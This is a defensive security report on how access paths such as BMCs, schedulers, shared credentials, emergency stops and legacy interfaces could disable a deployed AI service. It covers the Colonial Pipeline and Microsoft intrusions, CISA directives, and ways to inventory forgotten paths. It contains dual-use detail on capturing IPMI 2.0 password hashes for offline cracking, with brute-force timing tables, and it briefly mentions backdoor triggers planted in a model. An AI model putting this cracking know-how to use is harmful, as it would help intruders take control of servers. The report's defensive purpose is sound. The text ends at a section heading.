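# Hidden backdoors and forgotten maintenance interfaces in deployed AI systems: how one access path can disable a service, and how to prevent it

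## What a deployed AI system depends on and how it can be disabled

A deployed AI system is a trained model plus the buildings, servers, networks, software, passwords and files that keep it answering users. The large language models behind chat assistants run on servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do the many multiplications a model needs. Operators mostly maintain these servers remotely, by sending commands. An *access path* is any route, documented or not, by which a person or program can give commands to part of the system.

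Some access paths can be used to turn machines off, and an operator may have forgotten some of them or never known that they came with the equipment. An intruder who found one might be able to stop the whole service. How much an intruder could stop depends on what the path leads to, so this section first describes the parts of the system.

### From the power supply to the model

MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Its "Impact" section lists ways an intruder can manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data. Several of these match a particular layer of an AI service.

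At the lowest level, a deployed AI system depends on electricity and cooling. GPU servers turn nearly all the power they draw into heat, so if a hall's cooling fails, they soon slow down and then shut themselves off to avoid damage. The crudest way to disable the service is to cut the power, which an intruder can do remotely if the racks have power strips that accept commands over a network.

A deployed AI system also depends on its servers. Each server normally has a *baseboard management controller* (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard that can power the server on or off and rewrite its firmware, whatever the main operating system is doing. Firmware is the low-level software that controls a device's hardware. NIST, the US standards institute, explains that it is stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power goes off. An intruder who overwrites it can leave the machine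 unable to start. GPUs developed from video cards, which MITRE's *Firmware Corruption* (2019) lists among the devices that have their own firmware.

The network carries users' requests and, when a model is too big for one server, the traffic between the servers that share it. Operators commonly run a second network only for the BMCs, a form of *out-of-band management*, which means administering machines through a separate channel from the one that carries their ordinary work. Switches and routers also have firmware, and MITRE notes that corrupting the part that loads a network device's operating system may leave the device inoperable. The servers behind it would then be unreachable even though they still worked.

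A scheduler is a program that assigns work to servers and restarts it when it fails. Serving software loads the model on those servers and passes requests to it. Together with the credentials that command them, these programs form the *control plane*, which controls what many machines run but does none of that work itself. An attacker with access to the control plane can stop jobs. With many schedulers, an administrator can set the number of running copies of a program to zero in one instruction, which shuts down every copy, wherever it is. Microsoft's *Impact*, part of a guide to attacks on the widely used scheduler Kubernetes, lists resource hijacking alongside data destruction and denial of service. An intruder who fills the GPUs with other work can deprive the service of computing capacity without changing the model.

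Credentials are the passwords, keys and certificates that people and programs use to prove who they are. The serving software may need one to fetch the model, and the scheduler needs one to send commands to a server. An intruder can delete accounts, lock them, change their passwords or revoke their permissions, which MITRE classifies as account access removal. The AI service may keep running for a while afterward, because a running program often does not present its key again until it restarts. These changes can also lock out the people who would repair the damage.

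The model's weights and configuration are at the top. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produced. The configuration sets such things as the version in use and the standing instructions that precede each user's message. Both are files kept in the model store. Deleting the weights stops the service, but again with a delay, because servers that have already loaded them can keep answering until they restart. Altering the weights can be worse, because every machine stays up while the answers are wrong. MITRE warns of this kind of failure when it says that altered processes "can look fine".

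A user without administrative access can sometimes disable the service by sending it a harmful input. The input may crash the serving software. If someone has tampered with the model beforehand, the input may instead be a *trigger*, which makes the model behave as the attacker chose. A single bad input usually spoils only one answer. It disables the service only if it crashes a program that other users depend on or if the attacker can keep sending it.

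Each layer depends on the ones below it, down to the power supply, but higher layers tend to span more machines. A scheduler may control every rack, for example, while a breaker powers only some of them. An intruder could therefore disable more machines through the scheduler than through the breaker, although the higher layers are easier to repair.

### Interruption and lasting damage

A server with corrupted firmware can look the same from outside as one without power, but it may fail to start even when power is available.

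After a power cut, or after an intruder has stopped the jobs, the operator can restore power or restart the jobs and wait for the servers to start and load the model. Corrupted firmware can be harder to fix. In NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, Regenscheid warned that a successful attack could leave a system inoperable, "perhaps permanently", or until the original manufacturer reprograms it. In separate guidance on the BIOS, the firmware that starts a personal computer, NIST classes a corrupted BIOS as a permanent denial of service. A technician with the right tool can often rewrite the memory chip, but each board has to be repaired separately, and an operator with hundreds of dead boards may find it quicker to replace them. NIST's BIOS guidance also describes an attack in which the intruder plants malicious code in the BIOS and the machine keeps running with that code in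 place.

Deleting the model's data doesn't harm the hardware, but the service stays down until someone restores the model from a backup. If no backup survives, the operator has to train the model again, which for a large model can cost far more than a room full of motherboards.

Operators also cannot tell from a command's name how long its effects will last. According to MITRE's *System Shutdown/Reboot*, intruders may restart a machine after wiping its disk structures or disabling its recovery functions so that the damage takes effect sooner, and in some cases the machine may not start again. MITRE's *Service Stop* (2020), an entry for industrial control systems, explains that some services do not allow changes to their data while they run, so an intruder may stop them to destroy the data. An unexplained stop may therefore be the entire attack or one step in a more damaging one.

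### The same command from different senders

Operators cut power, rewrite firmware, stop jobs and revoke credentials as part of ordinary work, so none of these commands is hostile in itself. The main terms for access paths are easiest to tell apart when each is paired with a command that has both a legitimate and a hostile use.

A *maintenance interface* is an access path meant for repair, testing or administration, usually with more privileges than ordinary users have. The BMC is the clearest example. A technician uses it to power off a server before replacing a faulty GPU, and an intruder can send the same command to shut down a working server. In its work on embedded devices, MITRE notes that a device may also restart or shut down when someone switches it into a mode for testing, debugging, firmware loading or maintenance.

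A *legacy interface* is an access path from an earlier design or use that still works although nobody relies on it or maintains it. Suppose an operator builds a new web page for submitting jobs but leaves the old page connected to the scheduler. During the changeover, an engineer uses the old page to cancel every job left over from testing. A stranger who finds that page a year later can send the same request and cancel every job serving users.

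A *backdoor* is a way into a system that bypasses the normal access checks and that someone added on purpose, though not necessarily for a bad purpose. MITRE's *CWE-912* gives the example of a device with undocumented features that its designer added for analysing failures. The designer's engineers unlock these features by sending particular commands through a serial port before the device finishes checking its firmware at start-up. Attackers who extract and study the code learn the same commands, and can then read and write the device's memory and run their own code.

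An *emergency stop* is a documented way for authorised people to halt an AI system quickly. A duty manager might use it when the model starts giving out private data. An intruder who gains access to the same command can use it to cause an outage without having to build or test their own method, and making the stop faster or more reliable also makes it more useful to the intruder.

In all these cases, the two senders differ in authority, which software cannot detect directly. It can only check a stand-in, such as a password, a key or the network the command came from.

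### Which check is missing

The stand-in can fail in several ways that have names in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses. A weakness here is a type of mistake, not a specific hole in a specific product. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) reports 956 weaknesses in version 5.0, released in October 2026. Only a few directly concern access paths, and these overlap because they describe different aspects of the same path.

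MITRE defines hidden functionality (CWE-912) as functions that are undocumented, outside the specification and not reachable through any interface or command sequence obvious to users or administrators. Examples include malicious code, joke features and fixed accounts that developers leave in to reduce support costs. One product on MITRE's list is a wireless access point whose manual lists a web page as the only way to configure it, although a telnet server (an old kind of remote command line) is active by default. An operator relying on the manual would have no reason to look for the server.

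A narrower entry, MITRE's *CWE-510*, defines a trapdoor as hidden code that responds to a special input by letting its user past the normal security mechanism. This is close to the definition of a backdoor above, except that MITRE classifies trapdoors as embedded malicious code. The wider definition is more useful to an operator because motives are hard to establish from a piece of code, and an intruder can use a developer's well-meant shortcut just as easily.

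MITRE's *CWE-489* describes active debug code, which is testing code that is still switched on when the maker releases the product. Its example is a login script that takes a user name, a password and an optional third value called "debug". When that value is present, the script skips the password check, so a visitor can get in by adding a few characters to the web address. Developers commonly write "back door" code like this for testing and don't intend to ship it, so nobody considers it as a way in when designing or testing the finished product.

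With hard-coded credentials there is a check, but it does little good. MITRE's *CWE-798* separates two kinds:

- Inbound: the product compares the password it receives with one fixed in its own code. The fixed password is the same in every installation, and administrators usually cannot change or disable it without patching the program.
- Outbound: the product carries a fixed credential for some other system. Serving software with the model store's key written into its code would be an example.

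The inbound kind is the most relevant to a single overlooked path, because anyone who extracts the password from one copy of the product can enter every other copy they can reach, including those belonging to other organisations.

Missing authentication for a critical function, listed by MITRE as *CWE-306*, is a weakness in which software doesn't check who is using such a function, so anyone who finds it can use it. Developers often make this mistake because they assume a connection is private. For example, a program may check a login on one network port, then open a second port for the rest of the session and accept anything sent there, because the developer expected only the logged-in user to connect.

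That example is close to the problem of the alternate path. If the main path to a function requires a login and another path does not, the weakness is MITRE's *CWE-288*. If the other path has some protection but less than the main one, it is *CWE-420*. Both entries use the example of a register, a small storage cell in a chip, that has two addresses. The chip checks who is writing to the main address but not the other, so anyone who can write to the second address can bypass the check.

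Several of these labels can apply to one forgotten page. MITRE lists an asset-management program in which an old version of a script contained an undisclosed backdoor that let people export data without logging in. The script had hidden functionality and lacked authentication, and it was also a legacy interface as this report uses the term.

The distinction between the labels matters because the repairs differ. The maker should remove debug code before release. It can replace a built-in password with a first-login step that requires the buyer to set a strong one. For the alternate path, MITRE recommends routing all access through a single choke point that checks every request. This is good advice for keeping out intruders, but it adds another component that can break, which is a drawback for a service that has to stay up.

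These weaknesses can also occur in the power and cooling equipment that an AI system depends on. MITRE rates both hard-coded credentials and missing authentication as often prevalent in industrial control equipment, a category that includes much of this machinery. MITRE's entries for both weaknesses cite OT:ICEFALL, a 2022 study that reported 56 vulnerabilities in products from ten vendors. The study covered only selected products, so it cannot establish how common such faults are in data centres, but it gives operators a reason to check this equipment.

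### A hypothetical service on 1,000 servers

In this invented example, an operator runs a chat assistant on 1,000 GPU servers, 500 at each of two sites. Each site has one scheduler, one model store and one management network, which connects the site's 500 BMCs. Both sites run the same model, and the operator copies every new version to both stores.

The *reach* of an access path is the share of the service that someone can stop by using that path. If all 1,000 servers do an equal part of the work, reach is the number of servers that person can stop, divided by 1,000.

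| Access path | Servers it can stop | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| One BMC with its own password | 1 | 0.1% |
| One site's management network, where all BMCs accept the same password | 500 | 50% |
| Administrator access to one site's scheduler | 500 | 50% |
| Permission to delete files in one site's model store | 500, as they restart | 50% |
| An administrator credential that both schedulers accept | 1,000 | 100% |
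| Permission to publish a new model version to both stores | 1,000, as they load it | 100% |
| An emergency stop that covers both sites | 1,000 | 100% |

In this design, neither a single overlooked BMC nor one site's scheduler can disable the service. The paths with full reach all depend on something the two sites share: a credential, a model version or a stop command. A *single point of failure* is a component whose loss or misuse stops the whole service. The shared credential is one, but no single server, scheduler or store is. The shared credential would also undo much of the benefit of *defence in depth*, which means using several protective layers so that an intruder must defeat more than one. If the operator ran both sites from one scheduler, that scheduler's reach would also be 100%.

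At a reach of 50%, the share of users who lose the service depends on demand. When the service needs only 400 servers to meet demand, the surviving site can handle all the traffic, provided the operator can redirect it. When it needs 800, the surviving 500 can serve five-eighths of demand, and the remaining users wait or get errors.

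## Finding every access path, including the forgotten ones

An operator can only work out the reach of an access path it knows about. The table for the hypothetical 1,000-server service lists seven paths, but the operator of a real service has to find its own paths first, and its records will usually omit some.

### How access outlives its purpose

People ask for new access because they need it for a job. When the job ends, the access does no visible harm, so nobody has a reason to ask for its removal.

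Test systems are a common example. An engineer sets up a small copy of the service to try out a new model, gives it a key to the model store, and moves on when the trial ends. The copy keeps running and the key still works. Suppliers' accounts can be forgotten too. A cooling contractor may need a service account (a login for a program or an outside firm) to adjust pumps remotely. When the contract ends, the finance department stops the payments but may not know that the account exists.

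Old equipment and software can stay in place because they still work. A router works the same after its maker stops issuing security fixes. When an operator releases a second version of its programming interface (API), the set of commands other programs use to access the service, it normally leaves the first version running while customers switch over. One slow customer can keep the first version running for years, and it will lack any login checks that the engineers add only to the second.

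Changes of staff and ownership also leave old access paths open. A merger can bring in whole networks whose designers left before the sale. When an administrator resigns, the personnel department may close her main account but miss the keys she copied onto individual servers and the shared passwords she remembers.

Microsoft's published figures give some idea of the scale. *Securing our future* (2024) reported that the company had removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants, which are separate areas of Microsoft's cloud with their own users and permissions. A later report put the total at 6.3 million tenants. In July 2026, *Securing our future* (2026) put the number of unused applications at 1.4 million and said that the company had revoked public access to more than 732,000 resources. If the later application count includes the earlier one, Microsoft found nearly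 as many again after completing what it called a full iteration of the clean-up. Few organisations are as large as Microsoft, and an intruder could not necessarily have exploited everything it removed.

### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel consumed on the US East Coast. On 29 April 2021 an intruder logged in to its virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that lets staff reach a company's internal network from outside. Colonial's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. In *Prepared Statement*, Mandiant's chief technology officer told Congress that the intruder had used an employee's username and password with a legacy VPN profile, a saved set of connection settings that did not require a one-time passcode (Carmakal, 2021).

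In *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), Colonial's chief executive said that the company had not intended the profile to be in use. The transcript of his hearing, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), adds that Colonial normally required a second factor for remote access and that the stolen password was complicated. However, TechTarget's *Mandiant Compromised Colonial Pipeline password was reused* described it as reused, and complexity gives little protection once a password has leaked from somewhere else. Carmakal said that investigators might never learn how the intruders got the password. In Governing's *Bad Password Gave Colonial Pipeline Hackers Access*, he reported no evidence that anyone had tricked the employee with a fake message, and no sign of the attackers before 29 April.

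The intruders stole nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours, according to the committee's chairman, and encrypted computers on the company's business network. An employee found a ransom note just before 5:00 a.m. on 7 May and told the control centre's supervisor, who ordered a halt. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and by 6:10 had confirmed that all 5,500 miles of pipeline had stopped. They began restarting the lines on the evening of 12 May.

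Colonial's own staff stopped the pipeline to keep the malicious software out of a second network, which controlled the pipeline, if it had not already spread there. When Blount testified before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs a month later, Mandiant had not confirmed any evidence that the intruders had entered that network. He said that even a one percent chance that they had would have justified the shutdown, and that the company probably could not have determined for days whether they had.

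The case therefore supports the claim that one overlooked access path can disable a whole service, but a list of the systems that path was documented as reaching would have understated the danger. An AI operator that finds a ransom note on its office computers could face the same choice if it cannot tell whether the intruder has also reached its schedulers. To keep the service running, it would need enough separation between the office and scheduler networks, and good enough logs, to confirm quickly that the schedulers are safe.

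Before the attack, Colonial had hired specialists to try to break into its systems, but Blount said these penetration tests had not revealed the VPN, which the company "could not see". Senators also asked about a security review that the Transportation Security Administration had offered and Colonial had postponed. Blount thought it probably would not have found the VPN either, because the reviewers work from a questionnaire and do not go into the systems. He had an interest in saying so, but his reasoning is sound, because people answering a questionnaire cannot report an access path they do not know about.

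### Microsoft, November 2023 to January 2024

The intruders at Microsoft started from a less important account and needed more steps. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and the US and UK governments attribute it to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attack began in late November 2023, according to Microsoft (2024).

The group began with password spraying, trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. It kept the number of accounts and attempts low and sent the traffic through home internet connections so that the failed logins would not attract attention. A guessed password opened an account without a second login factor in an old test tenant.

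The test account led to an old test application. In its technical report on the attack, Microsoft said the application used OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on data under permissions someone has granted it. Although the application belonged to a test system, it had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. Splunk's *Hunting M365 Invaders* notes that the application's exact permissions are not clear from the public record.

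After taking over the application, the intruders created more applications and a new user account to approve those applications' access to the corporate environment. They then used the old application to give the new ones a role with access to mailboxes in Microsoft's hosted email system. The new applications also made the intrusion harder to end, because an attacker who controls such an application can keep using it after losing the account they first broke into.

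The intruders read email from a very small percentage of corporate accounts, including those of senior leaders, security staff and legal staff. At first they were looking for what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024, and its investigators traced it through the email system's activity logs.

Microsoft said that month that it had no evidence of access to customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard* (Dissent, 2024) reproduces a March statement in which the company said that the group was using information from the stolen email to gain, or try to gain, further access. The group had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. Closing the original path could not undo this, because the emails contained passwords or keys that worked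 elsewhere. After a theft like this, an operator also has to replace every credential the intruder could have read.

Neither statement reports an outage, so the case is evidence that a forgotten path can lead far into a company, but not that it can stop a service. Most of the path's reach came from the old application's permissions. An auditor who checked only the test account, and not what it could control, would have had little reason to worry. Microsoft said its current rules would require a second login factor if a team set up the same tenant today. The old tenant evidently lacked that protection, so companies still need to search for old systems even when they have stricter rules for new ones.

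### The search, step by step

An operator can search in the following order. Each step misses something, and the later ones cover some of the gaps.

1. Scan from outside. From a machine on the public internet, the operator tries every address it owns and records which ports answer. This is the most direct way to find a BMC or a scheduler's job page that someone has left open to the world. The scan misses addresses that the operator has forgotten it owns, such as those of an acquired company or of a cloud account that one team opened by itself. It also shows a VPN gateway as a single entry, however many old profiles the gateway accepts.

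2. Scan from inside. The operator repeats the scan from each internal network, including the management network, because a scan from the office may not be able to reach the BMCs. It will still miss machines that happen to be off, serial ports, and remote-support programs that call out to their maker instead of waiting for a connection. Firewall logs of outgoing traffic can help with the last of these. Scans sometimes crash old power and cooling controllers, so the operator should schedule those for a quiet time.

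3. List accounts, tokens and application permissions by last use. A token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. The lists come from the staff directory, the VPN, the cloud accounts, the scheduler and the model store. Microsoft advises closer scrutiny of any privilege that belongs to an unknown identity or to one no longer in use. Central lists omit accounts that exist only on a single device, such as a BMC's own logins. The date of last use can also mislead. On 30 April 2021 Colonial's old profile would have looked active, because an intruder had used it the day before.

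4. Compare the results with the network diagrams. A path that the scans found and the diagrams omit may be a forgotten one. If a path appears only on a diagram, somebody has to check whether it has gone or the scans missed it. The comparison cannot reveal a path that is absent from both. Nor does a good equipment list settle the matter: TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* says that Microsoft had recorded more than 99% of the physical assets on its production network, but a list of machines would not show an old test account or an application's permissions.

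5. Ask suppliers in writing what remote access they keep. The letter should ask which accounts and programs they use, which staff and subcontractors can use them, and how the operator can turn the access off. A written answer gives the operator something to hold the supplier to, but it contains only what the supplier knows and is willing to disclose. It is unlikely to reveal code that someone hid deliberately.

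6. Give each path an owner and an expiry date. The path stops working on that date unless the owner renews it. By September 2024 Microsoft was enforcing strict lifetimes for new test tenants. This step does nothing about paths that the first five missed, and owners may renew access without checking whether anyone needs it. Owners also leave, so the operator should reassign their paths before they go.

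Expiry dates can themselves cause an outage. If the credential that servers use to fetch the model expires unnoticed, the servers cannot load the model after their next restart. The credential's owner needs a warning well before it expires.

Some paths will have no owner. Deleting one immediately is risky because something important may depend on it, perhaps a billing program that runs once a quarter. It is safer to disable the path and keep the means to restore it for at least a full quarter. An operator with two sites can disable it at one site first. Operators should save the logs before disabling a path, in case an intruder has been using it.

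An operator can never be certain that it has found every access path, but it can roughly estimate how many are left. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two catches, and the same method works with two lists of access paths. Suppose the scans find 40 working paths and the diagrams show 30, with 24 on both lists. The diagrams then include 60% of the scanned paths. If they include 60% of all paths, there are 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46 different paths, so about four remain unknown. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes that the two lists miss paths independently, but scans often have trouble finding undocumented paths.

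### What US federal directives require

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) requires civilian federal agencies to carry out parts of this search. Its binding operational directives don't apply to private companies, but an AI operator could adopt the same deadlines.

CISA (2023) issued the first relevant directive, BOD 23-02, on 13 June 2023. It covers management interfaces that people can reach from the public internet on routers, switches, firewalls, VPN equipment, proxies and load balancers. It also covers out-of-band server management, and CISA's *BOD 23-02* gives the products iLO and iDRAC as examples, which are the BMCs of two large server makers, HPE and Dell. An agency has 14 days from the time it discovers such an interface, or hears of it from CISA, to do one of two things:

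- make the interface reachable only from an internal network, preferably an isolated one for management
- put a separate checkpoint in front of it that controls every access, which is the option CISA prefers

Agencies must also have controls that keep existing and new devices in this state. These controls matter because the 14 days start only when someone finds the interface. CISA also scans for exposed devices and tells agencies what it finds, so discovery does not depend entirely on an agency's own records.

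For AI operators, the main gap in this directive is that it exempts the web portals and APIs customers use to manage cloud services. An operator that rents cloud GPUs may be able to shut down every server through such a portal, and would have to protect it without the directive's guidance.

The second directive, BOD 26-02, covers edge devices that their makers no longer support. Edge devices, such as firewalls and VPN gateways, sit where an organisation's network meets the outside world. CISA issued the directive on 5 February 2026, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases BOD 26-02* (2026). Most of the deadlines below come from Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. The last comes from a news summary, Particle.news' *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace Unsupported Edge Devices*. It is consistent with the 24-month span in GovCIO Media's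 *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*.

| Time allowed | Date, counting from 5 February 2026 | What agencies must do |
|---|---|---|
| None | At once | Update devices that can still take a supported version, unless this would break a critical function |
| 3 months | 5 May 2026 | Make an inventory of devices on CISA's end-of-support list |
| 12 months | 5 February 2027 | Remove devices that were already past support |
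| 18 months | 5 August 2027 | Replace all the end-of-support devices they have identified |
| 24 months | 5 February 2028 | Have a process that keeps looking for such devices |

Official statements from 2026 confirm that attackers use old edge devices but give little indication of how often. CISA's background text, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *CISA releases directive on edge device risk mitigation*, refers to "widespread exploitation campaigns" without giving a count or a share of all intrusions. It says these devices attract attackers because they reach far into a network, often connect to identity management systems, and no longer receive fixes for new flaws. In a fact sheet on IC3, the FBI's internet crime site, agencies including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that state-backed attackers use unsupported firewalls, routers and VPN gateways to enter networks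 and stay in them. These warnings justify replacing the devices, but an operator cannot use them to calculate the yearly chance that someone will misuse a particular one.

Neither directive would likely have prevented the two intrusions above. Colonial's intruders used a staff login on a VPN, not a management interface, and BOD 26-02 would have applied only if the VPN equipment was out of support. At Microsoft, the weak points were a cloud account and an application's permissions. An operator that met every deadline would still need to list its accounts and permissions.

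### Deciding which path to close first

A search may find more access paths than an operator can handle at once. CISA's BOD 26-04 addresses a similar problem with software. It directs agencies to prioritise security updates by risk, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). A small calculation with invented inputs shows why the same approach is useful for access paths.

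Suppose an operator knows of 40 access paths, and an intruder has a 0.5% chance of misusing each one in a given year. If the paths are independent, the chance of no misuse that year is 0.995^40, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one misuse is about 18%.

Now add one forgotten path with a 20% yearly chance of misuse, perhaps because it has no second login factor and nobody reads its logs. The chance of a year without misuse falls to 0.82 × 0.8, or about 65%, so the chance of at least one misuse rises to about 35%. The operator can compare several ways of reducing it:

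| Action | Chance of at least one misuse in a year |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 34.5% |
| Close one of the 40 known paths | 34.2% |
| Halve the risk of all 40 known paths | 27.6% |
| Close all 40 known paths | 20.0% |
| Close the forgotten path | 18.2% |

With these numbers, closing the forgotten path reduces the total risk more than closing all the others combined. This result depends on the 20% figure for the forgotten path, which no operator could know precisely. At 2%, the forgotten path would raise the total only from about 18% to about 20%, and halving the risk of the known paths would be the better choice.

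The calculation also assumes that each path is misused independently of the others, which is often a poor assumption. If all 40 known paths accept the same password, an intruder who learns it can misuse all of them. In the extreme case, where the paths are either all misused or all safe, the chance of any misuse among them is 0.5% rather than the 18% calculated by assuming independence, but any misuse would involve all 40 paths.

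The table also treats every misuse as equally serious. To correct for this, the operator can multiply each path's chance of misuse by its reach. In the 1,000-server example, a forgotten BMC with its own password has a reach of 0.1%, so a 20% chance of misuse gives an expected loss of 0.02% of the service. A well-known administrator credential that both schedulers accept has a reach of 100%, so a 0.5% chance of misuse gives an expected loss of 0.5%, 25 times as much. By this measure, the operator should deal with the shared credential first.

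An operator rarely knows the reach of a path it has just found, which weakens this ranking. Microsoft's test account would have scored close to zero until someone traced the old application's permissions. An operator should therefore trace a forgotten path's permissions fully before ranking it low. If nobody relies on the path, disabling it may take less work than estimating its risk.

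## Securing server management controllers and remote power equipment

Technicians need baseboard management controllers (BMCs) to revive servers that have stopped responding, so an operator cannot disable these controllers as it could an unused access path. The hypothetical 1,000-server service has 1,000 BMCs to secure, as well as the network-controlled equipment that supplies its power and cooling.

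### What a BMC can do and why the server doesn't see it

A BMC has its own processor, memory, storage chip, operating system and user accounts. It runs whenever the server has mains power, even when the server is shut down. According to *Lights Out*, Moore's (2026) slides for a talk at the Black Hat security conference, a single BMC login lets a user control the server's power, rewrite the firmware, watch the server's screen, type as if at its keyboard, and start it from a disk image of their choice.

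IPMI, the older standard for sending commands to BMCs, has several privilege levels. In 24 of the 25 product entries that Moore compared, the firmware assigns power control to the level below administrator. An operator who gives a contractor an account at that level for routine monitoring has probably also given the contractor the ability to turn the server off. Moore adds that a device may enforce different privileges from those its firmware registers, so it is worth testing one account at each level.

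Security software on the server can't detect most of what the BMC does because it runs inside the server's operating system and can inspect only what that system has access to. A power-off command arrives over the BMC's own network connection, and the BMC carries it out in hardware. The server's log may simply stop. *The Eavesdropping System in Your Computer* (Schneier, 2013) relayed a warning that BMC activity is "essentially invisible" to anyone who lacks a skilled hardware specialist or full control of the BMC's operating system. An intruder's changes to the BMC can also remain after the operator reinstalls the server's operating system.

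Security teams overlook BMCs partly for organisational reasons. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* points out that companies often treat BMCs as a hardware matter outside the security team's work, and recommends giving one team clear ownership of them.

### How a BMC ends up on the public internet

Network diagrams usually show two cables per server, one for ordinary traffic and one that connects the BMC to a separate management network. Many motherboards also let the BMC share the server's ordinary network port, so that a single cable carries both kinds of traffic. The server's network chip then passes anything addressed to the BMC along an internal link.

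The BMC still has its own network address, but it now sits behind the server's switch port and access rules that were written for the server. If the server answers users directly from the internet, its network may also give the BMC a public address, and strangers can then reach the BMC's login. The network diagram still shows a separate management network, which may well exist and work correctly for every other machine.

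A BMC can end up on a shared network port without anyone having chosen to put it there. Moore notes that the board's designer decides whether sharing is possible, years before the network is designed, and that an administrator can switch modes with a command. Some BMCs also have a failover setting that moves them to the shared port when the dedicated port has no connection. If a technician unplugs the management cable on such a machine and forgets to reconnect it, the BMC may move onto the public network.

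Engineers can check remotely whether a baseboard management controller (BMC) is connected through a switch port meant for ordinary server traffic. Each switch keeps a table of the hardware addresses detected on each port, and a BMC's address should never be listed for a port meant for server traffic.

### The IPMI 2.0 login flaw

Exposure matters more for BMCs than for many other devices because of a flaw in IPMI 2.0, a standard from 2004. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* dates the standard to February 2024, which must be a misprint, because the flaw has been listed in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue since 2013, as CVE-2013-4786.

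An IPMI 2.0 login has four steps:

1. The caller asks to open a session and proposes which algorithms to use. The BMC replies with a session number.
2. The caller sends a random number and the name of an account.
3. The BMC sends back its own random number, its identifier and a check value.
4. The caller sends a different check value to prove that it knows the password.

The check value in step 3 is a keyed hash (HMAC), a short code that anyone can compute from a message and a secret key but cannot run backwards to recover the key:

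check value = HMAC(password; session numbers, random numbers, identifier, requested role, username)

The caller already has everything in this formula except the password. It can therefore stop after step 3, guess a password, compute the resulting check value, and compare it with the real one. If they match, the guess is almost certainly right. If not, the caller can try another password.

The caller does all the guessing on their own computers. The BMC receives only one unfinished login, which looks much like a dropped connection, so there are no wrong passwords to trigger the kind of lockout that websites and office networks commonly apply after several failed attempts.

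In step 3, the BMC produces the correct check value to prove that it also knows the password and is not an impostor. But with a simple keyed hash, whichever side sends its proof first gives the other side a value to test password guesses against, and IPMI 2.0 makes the BMC go first. Newer login methods let both sides prove that they know a password without exposing it to this kind of guessing.

The design also requires a BMC to store each password in a recoverable form, because the BMC needs the password itself to compute the check value. Moore points out that someone who reads the BMC's storage chip can recover the password too. A well-run website stores only a one-way scrambled form of each password, so a thief who copies the list still has to guess the passwords.

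The flaw is in the IPMI standard, so any BMC that follows the standard correctly has it. Dell's *Data Domain*, a support page for its storage systems, states that no patch exists and recommends disabling network access to IPMI.

### Lava's measurement, 2026

On 6 May 2026 the security company Lava used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to count the BMCs that answered IPMI from the public internet. According to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026), Lava found 36,872, and about two-thirds of them (24,650) returned a password-derived check value before login.

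Lava then tested guesses against the values it had collected. On 2,340 BMCs, a named account such as "root" had a password from a public wordlist. On another 6,240, the account with a blank username had a weak password. Techzine's *Old IPMI vulnerability affects over 24,000 servers* reports that these 6,240 "accepted a blank username during login", but BTW Media describes both groups as matches between a guess and a captured value, which does not involve logging in.

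BTW Media also cautions that Lava counted addresses, and one address can lead to several machines or be reassigned after the scan. The study does not show how many intruders had already found the same BMCs. Lava did find a BMC login page with a ransom note demanding 0.3 bitcoin, which suggests that at least one intruder had, though nobody has confirmed that the server's data was encrypted.

The finding closest to AI services concerns a US company that rents out whole GPU servers and has a published policy allowing outsiders to test its internet-facing systems. Help Net Security reports that Lava tested two neighbouring addresses there, both belonging to current Supermicro boards, and recovered both factory passwords. The researchers did not log in. They told the company the same day, and it closed the exposure. Two servers are too few to judge GPU hosting in general, but they show that one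 GPU hosting company had left BMCs with factory passwords open to the internet.

### How long a password lasts

Supermicro once shipped every BMC with the same password. According to BTW Media, the company began giving each affected new system its own password, printed on a label, in November 2019. Each password is ten capital letters, which gives 26^10, or about 141 trillion, possibilities. Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour, or about 39 billion guesses a second.

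The table applies the same rate to other kinds of random password. On average, the right one turns up halfway through the search.

| Random password | Possibilities | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 8 capital letters and digits | 36^8, about 2.8 trillion | 72 seconds |
| 10 capital letters | 26^10, about 141 trillion | 1 hour |
| 10 capitals, small letters and digits | 62^10, about 840,000 trillion | 8 months |
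| 16 capital letters | 26^16, about 4.4 × 10^22 | 35,000 years |
| 16 capitals, small letters and digits | 62^16, about 4.8 × 10^28 | 39 billion years |

Lava's figure of an hour may be too high. HPE's factory passwords have the format in the first row, and Help Net Security reports that a laboratory server with eight newer GPUs searched that format in 32 seconds, less than half the time in the table. At that speed, Supermicro's ten letters would last about 27 minutes. The format in the last row would still take tens of thousands of years to search, even with equipment a million times faster.

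These times assume a random password. A company's name followed by the year may be 16 characters long and still be among the first million guesses.

A separate password on each BMC still helps, even when the format is weak. The random numbers in the formula differ for every login, so an intruder has to search for each password separately. Eight GPUs would need up to 500 hours, or about three weeks, to find the passwords for the 500 BMCs at one site of the hypothetical service, compared with an hour at most if the BMCs shared one password. The delay helps only if someone notices the attack in that time, and an intruder with more GPUs can shorten it.

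### Exposure inside company networks

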